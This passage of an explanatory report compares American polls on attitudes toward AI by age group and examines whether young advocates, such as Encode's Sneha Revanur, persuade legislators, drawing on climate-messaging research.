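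| General concern | Quinnipiac University, Mar. 19–23, 2026; 1,397 adults | "very concerned" or "somewhat concerned" about AI | Gen Z: 78%; millennials: 81%; Gen X: 79%; boomers: 82%; silent: 72% |
| General concern | Gallup, Feb. 24–Mar. 4, 2026; 1,572 people | "Artificial intelligence makes me" anxious | 14–29: 42% |
| Jobs | McClain and Park, same June survey | AI will lead to "fewer jobs in the U.S. over the next 20 years" | 18–29: 73%; 30–49: 74%; 50–64: 72%; 65+: 63% |
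| Jobs | Quinnipiac University, same March survey | AI is likely to cause "a decrease in the number of job opportunities for people" | Gen Z: 81%; millennials: 71%; Gen X: 67%; boomers: 66%; silent: 57% |
| Jobs | Harvard Institute of Politics, fall 2025; 2,040 people | AI will "take away more opportunities from you" than it creates | 18–29: 44% |
| Catastrophe | The Blaze, Sept. 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant or moderate risk of it | All adults: 63%; no age figures |
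| Regulation | Quinnipiac University, same March survey | Government is not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" | Gen Z: 78%; millennials: 75%; Gen X: 76%; boomers: 74%; silent: 55% |
| Pace | Pew Research Center, same February survey | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% in every age group |
| Pace | Labow and Pointer, Sept. 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | Under 30: 70%; 60+: 60% |

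The sample details for Gallup's survey come from Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), and Harvard's sample size comes from Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?*

### How large a gap has to be

Small differences between age groups can arise by chance, because a national poll may include only a couple of hundred people under 30. Suppose a poll includes 180 people under 30 and 220 over 65, and about half of each group answers yes. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, is:

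√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 180 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 220) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points

If the two age groups held the same views, 95 percent of samples would show a gap smaller than about 10 points (1.96 × the standard error of 5.0 points). The gap therefore has to be at least that large to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

Most real polls need a larger gap than the 10 points in the example, because pollsters give some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population, and this adds to the error. Quinnipiac's overall margin of error of 3.3 points is about 1.26 times that of a simple random sample of 1,397 people. At that rate, the 10 points become about 12.

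By this standard, Quinnipiac's 4-point gap between Gen Z and boomers on regulation could easily be chance, while its 15-point gap on jobs probably isn't. The AP-NORC result is closer to the threshold. If a fifth of its respondents were under 30 and three-tenths were 60 or older, the gap would have to be about 8 points to meet the standard, so a 10-point gap would meet it.

Pollsters can make their results for young people more precise by interviewing more of them. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a British study by the Policy Institute at King's College London, included a separate sample of 1,000 university students. Larger samples don't reduce bias from a question's wording or from who agrees to take part.

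### Use and general concern

Young people are no longer the only heavy users of AI, and older people are no longer the only ones who worry about it. People aged 30 to 49 now use chatbots almost as much as those under 30, and slightly more of them use one daily (34 versus 31 percent). Older people still use AI much less, but NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the age gap was narrowing as of November 2025.

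Young adults have become nearly as concerned about AI as older adults. In 2024, 39 percent of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 59 percent of those 65 and older. By June 2026 the gap had shrunk from 20 points to 4, and McClain and Park describe the two groups as on par.

On some questions, young adults are now the most negative about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48 percent of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and older. But 21 percent of the older group were unsure, against 8 percent of the younger. Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8.

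In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47 percent of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024. The figure for all adults was 39 percent.

### Jobs

Most adults in every age group expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but polls differ on whether young people are the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z was the most likely to expect job losses, by a wide margin. In Pew's, adults under 30 were about as likely to expect them as those aged 30 to 64. Gallup found that 75 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years, compared with 79 percent of all adults and 84 percent of those aged 45 to 59. In May, CBS News (2026) also found that younger people were less likely than older people to expect job losses.

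Question wording may explain some of this. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities", which may make people think of looking for a first job, while Pew and Gallup asked about the number of jobs in the country. Someone who expects total employment to stay steady could still think that companies will hire fewer beginners.

People also answer differently when asked about their own jobs. Although 81 percent of Gen Z told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, only 26 percent of those with a job worried that AI would make it obsolete, compared with 35 percent of employed boomers. By contrast, a May poll by YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. YouGov's question may also have covered jobs that young people hope to get.

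Young people's views in the Harvard poll differed by party and gender. Young Democrats were more likely than young Republicans to expect AI to take away opportunities (52 versus 37 percent), and young women were more likely to expect this than young men (48 versus 40 percent). Overall, 59 percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, with 33 percent calling it a minor threat and 26 percent a major one.

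### Catastrophe

The clearest age comparison on extinction is a 2023 YouGov poll, in which adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. Naming a cause can increase worry. Fewer people in the poll were concerned about human extinction in general than about several specific causes of it, including AI.

The 2023 gap may no longer exist. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Worry among older people may have changed as much as it did among liberals.

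Among polls from September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gives the best hint about age. It found that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own. Two other polls from that month give figures for adults of all ages. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

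### Regulation and a slowdown

The generations largely agree on regulation. About three-quarters of every generation up to the boomers told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The silent generation's figure was much lower, mainly because 36 percent had no opinion. Party mattered far more than age, with 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans saying the government should do more.

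An age gap in views on the pace of AI may have opened over the summer. In February, Pew found almost no difference by age, but in late September, AP-NORC found young adults 10 points more likely than people 60 and older to say AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that young people were more concerned about the pace. The incidents may have alarmed young adults more, but the change is uncertain because the Pew and AP-NORC polls used different questions and age groups.

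Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from wanting a law to slow it. Pointer's article confuses the two by reporting that 70 percent of young adults thought AI "should be slowed", which AP-NORC did not ask. CBS found that people generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

In the Politico poll of 12,407 adults in six countries, 48 percent of Americans supported a pause and 31 percent opposed it. The Russian news report *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (72news.ru) gives figures of 50.8 percent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France, 47.7 for the United States and 45.1 for Germany. It describes these as the shares worried about uncontrolled AI, but the American figure matches support for a pause, so the others probably measure that too. Opinion is similar across these five countries, but the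 results have no age breakdown, so it is unclear whether the American pattern by age holds elsewhere.

The generations differ more on military uses of AI than on regulation in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 58 percent of Gen Z opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36 percent of boomers. Gen Z also opposed using AI to choose military targets, by 69 to 24 percent.

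### Why heavy users can also be worried

People often use a technology because they need it, whether or not they like it. In Gallup's Gen Z survey, 52 percent of school students thought they would need to know how to use AI for college or other further study. A student who expects classmates and employers to use AI takes a risk by refusing to use it, even if she wishes nobody had it.

AI can also help with a task now and do harm later. In one survey finding, 56 percent of Gen Z agreed that AI helps them finish work faster, but 80 percent thought that relying on such tools was likely to make learning harder in the future. Similarly, a worker may save time with a chatbot and still expect it to reduce hiring. These views are consistent because the benefit and the harm come at different times or fall on different people.

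Young people who use AI daily worry about it less than those who never use it. In Gallup's survey, 28 percent of daily users said AI made them anxious and 18 percent said it made them angry, compared with 60 and 59 percent of those who never used it. Young people's apparent combination of heavy use and worry therefore comes partly from averaging enthusiasts with people who avoid AI. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may stay away from it. Even among daily users, the share who were excited about AI fell by 18 points in a year.

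Concern was higher among people who said they knew more about AI, which is different from using it often. Half of the adults who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Some in the first group may have read about AI because they were already worried.

### Age, cohort and period effects

A gap between young and old can have three causes:

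- An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. For example, people may worry about AI while looking for a first job and relax once they have a career.
- A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Route Fifty that Gen Z's distrust of AI might be linked to revelations about the harms of social media as they were growing up. If so, they may still distrust AI at 50.
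- A period effect comes from events that change opinion across the population, such as the release of ChatGPT or the Hugging Face attack.

One poll can't separate the effects of age, generation and events. Everyone who was 25 in 2026 was born around 2001, so their answers could reflect their age or their generation. One poll also can't show what an event changed, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. Repeated polls help, but they can't fully separate the three effects, because a person's age and birth year together determine the year of the survey. Researchers have to add an assumption, such as that one of the effects is small.

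Pew's yearly results rule out some simple explanations. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which strongly suggests a period effect, meaning a change that affects all ages at once. Between 2024 and 2026, the share rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 4 points among those aged 30 to 49, fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64, and stayed level among those 65 and older.

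The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to the 55 percent that Pew found in 2026. That rise is too large to come only from new people entering the age group. People who were 18 to 24 in 2021 were 23 to 29 in 2026, so the two under-30 groups share 7 of their 12 birth years. If people born in those shared years had stayed at 31 percent, about 89 percent of those who had turned 18 since 2021 would have had to be more concerned than excited, which is very unlikely. Many young people must have changed their minds, probably because events such as a worsening job market affected them more than older adults.

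Opinion may also be changing too quickly for yearly polls to track. In autumn 2026 the pollster David Shor, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd among 39 issues.

### Are youth groups typical of their generation?

Groups such as Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Design It For Us want more regulation of AI. Polls show that most young Americans and most baby boomers do too, so they offer little evidence that older people oppose stronger rules.

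The groups are less typical of young people in their priorities. Jobs are a major worry for young people, but Encode's main legislative successes, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, do little about employment. In Quinnipiac's poll, Gen Z was much more opposed than boomers to military surveillance with AI. Government surveillance was one of Encode's main subjects until about 2022, but Encode now gives it much less attention.

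It is unclear whether the groups are typical of young people on catastrophic risk. In 2023, young adults worried about extinction more than older people did, and they may still. But that does not necessarily mean they want a group to put catastrophe first. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, people aged 18 to 24 put existential risk only fourth of six themes.

There is also little evidence of what young people think about the specific policies these campaigns propose. Asking whether the government is doing enough doesn't show whether young people support outside audits, incident reports or age checks, or what they would give up to get them. Most of these polls leave out people under 18, whom many chatbot laws are meant to protect. Gallup's survey includes teenagers, but its report covers their feelings about AI, school and work rather than the laws they want.

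## Whether young messengers persuade

Young Americans want AI regulation about as much as most older groups do, so youth groups need another reason for legislators to give them special attention. They usually make a generational appeal, arguing that young people will live longest with AI's effects or already suffer its harms. Revanur made one in April 2024 when she posted about her testimony to the California Senate. According to American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*, she began, "I'm a 19-year-old from San José", and said the bill would mean a safer future "for my generation".

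### Four reasons to listen to young people

The most common appeal is that young people have more at stake. At 16, Revanur told BusinessLIVE that "in the future, we have the most to lose". A 20-year-old may live with a decision for 60 years, and a 75-year-old for perhaps 12. This is a good reason to consult young people, especially those under 18, who can't vote, about slow changes such as those in work and schooling.

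The appeal is weaker for a sudden catastrophe, which is now one of Encode's main concerns. Young people would lose more years of life if an engineered pathogen spread next year, but people of every age have a strong reason to prevent that. Revanur came close to conceding this in a 2024 Time essay when she wrote of gambling with the safety of "my generation—and every generation before and after it".

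Young people's large stake in AI doesn't show which policy is right. Encode Justice wrote in its AI 2030 plan that young people have "the most to gain — and the most to lose", but a 20-year-old who expects AI to cure diseases could cite the potential gain to argue for faster development.

A second appeal of young messengers is that they know the technology better. The Up and Up's *First look* introduced Design It For Us as a coalition of "digital natives" when the group released an AI policy platform before the 2024 election. In *Tech bros hate this college student*, a September 2025 column, Anita Chabria of the Los Angeles Times called herself a "tech idiot" who struggles to change her phone's brightness and urged readers to listen to young people who understand AI.

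Teenagers can tell a committee things its members may not know, such as how classmates find a nudify app or get around an age check. But using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone how companies train and test models, and people in their thirties and forties use chatbots almost as much. Revanur says she underestimated AI until ChatGPT came out, more than two years after she started Encode. Before announcing its platform, Design It For Us looked beyond its members' experience and worked with Data for Progress, a liberal think tank, to find out what likely voters of all ages thought.

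Young people who have suffered a particular harm have a stronger claim to authority, but on fewer subjects. A deepfake victim such as Elliston Berry can say what happened, how her school and the platform responded, and what would have helped, but her experience doesn't show how common the harm is or whether a bill would prevent it. Her authority comes from that experience, so an adult victim would have it too, while a young advocate who retells her story would not. Campaigners on catastrophic risk can't make this appeal, because nobody has lived through the kind of disaster that SB 53 is meant to prevent.

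Finally, young advocates can say they have no financial stake in AI companies. Revanur described Encode to Chabria as a "balanced, objective, thoughtful third party" that could watch over the industry. This independence is a reason to trust Encode more than an AI company on how much a rule would cost the company. But it doesn't favor young people over other independent advocates, such as a retired engineer with no shares in AI companies.

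Young advocates may also have non-commercial interests. Their groups depend on donors with their own views about AI, and the work can help their careers. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blogger who supported that bill joked that the campaign would look good on the students' "college applications". OpenAI questioned Encode's independence more seriously when it demanded to know whether Elon Musk was funding the group, a suspicion Revanur called "ridiculous and baseless". Encode could answer such questions more fully if it published the amounts and dates of its donations as well as the donors' names.

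### The "Greta Thunberg of AI"

A young spokesperson can bring a campaign press coverage, invitations and a larger audience. She may also make people who hear its message more likely to believe it, but this effect is much harder to trace.

Journalists began comparing Revanur with the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg early on. In 2021 BusinessLIVE wrote that she wanted to do for digital rights what Thunberg's movement had done for the climate. Politico called her the "Greta Thunberg of AI" in May 2023, and the Indian newspaper The Hindu later repeated the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists used the label in a headline in January 2024. A month later The Ink (2024) introduced her as "the college student trying to protect you from an 'A.I. Chernobyl'".

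In September 2023, between the Politico and Bulletin articles, *TIME* put Revanur on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. She was the youngest person on the list, and her biography on Encode's website still mentions this.

Revanur's age alone doesn't explain this attention. The comparison with Thunberg already existed in 2021, when she was younger and so more unusual, but it became a regular label only after ChatGPT made AI a major news story. Journalists then needed people to write about, and a student who had been campaigning for three years was an obvious choice.

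Some of this coverage also helped explain policy. Chabria opened her column with Revanur but spent much of it on SB 53, which she compared to a smoke alarm in a house where someone has left the stove on. Readers who came for a story about a student also learned what the bill required, days before legislators were due to vote on it.

A campaign can reach a large audience without a young messenger, though. Encode reached its largest known audience through a thread about OpenAI's subpoena. Its author, Nathan Calvin, is the group's lawyer, not a student. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI world probably formed their first impression of Encode from that dispute.

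### The 2023 letter and the White House meeting

In May 2023, the month Politico gave Revanur the label, several youth organizations, including Encode, sent a joint letter to Congress and the White House science office. They wanted young people on the boards that oversee AI or advise the government about it, so that they would take part in "decisions" as well as discussions, as InfluenceWatch puts it.

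It is unclear whether any federal body created a seat for a young person in response. Good evidence would be a law or charter that reserved one, or a board membership list that included a youth representative.

The clearest sign of access that year was a July 12 meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil* (2023) lists ten guests, including Revanur and the heads of the AFL-CIO and AARP. The letter may have helped Revanur get the invitation, but officials probably knew of her already. The Hindu reports that she had advised the science office on a nonbinding AI framework, part of a project dating from 2022.

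Revanur's place on the guest list shows how much access a small group could gain through press attention. Encode Justice had one seat at the meeting, the same as AARP, which represents older Americans and has tens of millions of members. The Bulletin put Encode Justice's membership at 900 six months later.

Each guest at the meeting had little time to influence policy. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, began by saying "I know we're short on time", according to its *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights* (2023). Even if the ten guests had shared a full hour and no official had spoken, each would have had six minutes.

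An invitation is token if the organizers want a young person present but don't intend to let her affect the decision. One meeting can't show whether that was true here. It is better evidence of a real role if officials send the guest a draft in advance, invite her back, and explain which of her suggestions they rejected. Even a permanent seat can be token if officials choose an agreeable young person or give her one vote among twenty. Encode probably had more influence as a sponsor of SB 53, a role open to people of any age, than a youth seat would have given it.

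### What would show that age persuades?

A messenger effect is the change in a message's persuasiveness caused by who delivers it, when the content stays the same. To measure one, researchers could show people the same two-minute statement in favor of an AI bill and tell each person, at random, that the speaker was either a 19-year-old student or a 45-year-old policy director. Any difference in support for the bill, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the speaker's description.

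Experiments like this on AI are hard to find. The message tests that campaigners cite mostly vary what people read about AI, not who tells them. One reason may be the large sample that such an experiment needs. The number of people in each group is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who support the bill. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If the student raised support from 50 to 55 percent, the researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or more than 3,100 in total, to detect the change.

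The experiment would be even harder to run on legislators, the audience that matters most for a bill. California has 120 legislators, so even if all of them took part, with 60 in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 25 percentage points or more.

### Evidence from climate campaigns

The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues (2019) ran a two-year experiment in coastal North Carolina to see whether children could influence their parents. Some middle school students followed a curriculum that included climate change, and others did not. The researchers measured the families' concern before and after.

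Concern about climate change rose by nearly 23 percent on average among parents whose children followed the curriculum, and by 28 percent among conservative parents, according to the World Economic Forum's *Children could influence their parents views on climate change* (2019). North Carolina Sea Grant reports that concern also rose in the control group, though much less, so the lessons caused only part of these increases.

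*Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* reports that the lessons had the strongest effects on fathers and conservative parents. Both groups had started with the least concern, so they had the most room to change. Daughters seemed especially effective at raising their parents' concern.

This is good evidence that children can change their parents' minds by passing on what they learn in lessons. It doesn't show that a child persuades better than an adult, because the researchers compared children who had the lessons with children who did not. The information itself may explain most of the effect, and a grandparent who took the same course might have been just as persuasive.

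The setting was also very different from a legislative hearing. Lawson and colleagues expected children to succeed partly because of their "special relationship" with their parents, which a witness doesn't have with a senator. The students had help talking to their parents and far more time than a witness gets. The researchers measured parents' concern, which may not lead them to support a particular law.

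The study is more relevant to the classroom talks that Encode gave in its early years. If students took those lessons home, some of their parents may have become more worried about AI. Vidya Bharadwaj, who ran the talks, told BusinessLIVE that "the message really lands when it comes from your peers", but she was talking about students persuading other students. Their similarity in age may be the important factor, in which case a 60-year-old legislator might respond best to someone of the same age.

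Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,303 American adults for *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (2021). People who were more familiar with Thunberg, a famous young activist, were more likely to say they intended to take collective action on global warming. They also believed more strongly that people can make a difference by acting together, and this belief statistically accounted for at least part of the link between familiarity and intention.

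The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show cause and effect. Thunberg may have inspired people to act, or people who already planned to act may have learned about her by following climate news. To reduce this problem, the researchers controlled for each person's support for climate activism, and the link remained. But they acknowledged in The Conversation's *Greta Thunberg effect* that they could not be sure the link reflected Thunberg's own influence rather than that of climate activism in general.

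The survey also can't separate the effect of Thunberg's youth from that of her fame, since it didn't compare her with an equally well-known adult activist. Revanur is far less famous, so even if the Thunberg effect is real, hers would probably be much smaller. Any such effect may come from encouraging people who already agree, which would help organizers fill a student walkout but wouldn't necessarily win over a skeptical legislator.

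Partisanship is another reason to be careful with both studies. Americans were deeply divided by party over climate change, and Lawson and colleagues thought children might get past that division because their parents trusted them. On AI, majorities in both parties already say the government should regulate more, so a young messenger has less resistance to overcome.

### How lawmakers and opponents treat young advocates

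Most evidence of what lawmakers think of young AI advocates is secondhand or comes from allies. Lea-Ann Tratten, a lobbyist, told Chabria that lawmakers had at first dismissed Revanur's group, Encode, with an attitude of "who are you, you're nothing". By September 2025, she said, it had "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Encode had hired Tratten in 2024, so she had reason to describe its progress generously.

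If Tratten is right, the legislators' change of attitude is evidence against the idea that youth simply helps, because they ignored Revanur when she was younger. Chabria credits the change to "sheer persistence", and by 2025 Encode also had lawyers and a professional lobbyist. Lawmakers may have started listening because Encode had become more like the other organizations that lobby them.

Senator Ted Cruz was much warmer about Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, but they were victims speaking in favor of his own bill. His praise doesn't show how he would treat a young policy advocate who disagreed with him.

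Chabria reports that some of Encode's detractors have mocked its members' age by calling them "backpack kids". She also notes that "Greta Thunberg of AI" can be praise or an insult, depending on the speaker's politics. The comparison can make a campaigner famous, but it can also put off conservatives who dislike Thunberg. That is a problem for Encode, which needs Republican votes against federal preemption.

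OpenAI, the opponent with the most at stake, sent subpoenas to find out who was behind Encode, as a company might do with any serious adversary, rather than dismissing the group as children.

Two signatories of the AI 2030 plan gave the South China Morning Post different reasons for supporting it. Audrey Tang, a former minister in Taiwan, said she liked its "comprehensive approach to ethical AI development". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, who founded a Chinese center for safe AI, said that "young people should be heard". Only Zhu's reason depends on the authors' age.

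Youth seems to matter less among AI safety researchers. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that they rarely treat a junior person as "not worth my while", an attitude she said was common in other fields. But she was talking about getting advice from them, and they already share many of her concerns.

### Who can speak for a generation?

Nobody elected the leaders of these groups to represent young people, but most adult advocates are unelected too. This is mainly a problem when a group claims to speak for a generation rather than only for itself, as Encode Justice did in 2024 and Revanur now declines to do.

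Young people also disagree with one another. About a fifth of Gen Z adults in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll did not say that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. An AI company could easily find a sincere 19-year-old to argue that delay would deprive her generation of jobs or medical treatments. She would have as much at stake as Revanur, and might know the technology just as well. A legislator who had supported a bill mainly because young people asked for it would have no basis for choosing between the two women.

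Young spokespeople also grow older. In 2024 Revanur could open with her age, but by 2026 she was in her early twenties and had left college. 80,000 Hours still introduced her as having founded a nonprofit "at the age of only 15", but her youth was now part of her biography. She can now point to six years of experience, which may count for more with legislators. She has complained that technology lobbyists have an advantage because some have spent 10 or 15 years building relationships in government.

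Experience therefore probably makes an advocate more credible, but she also becomes less of a novelty to the press. A group that wants teenage spokespeople has to keep finding new ones. Encode once had hundreds of student volunteers to choose from, but it has given up the chapters that recruited them.
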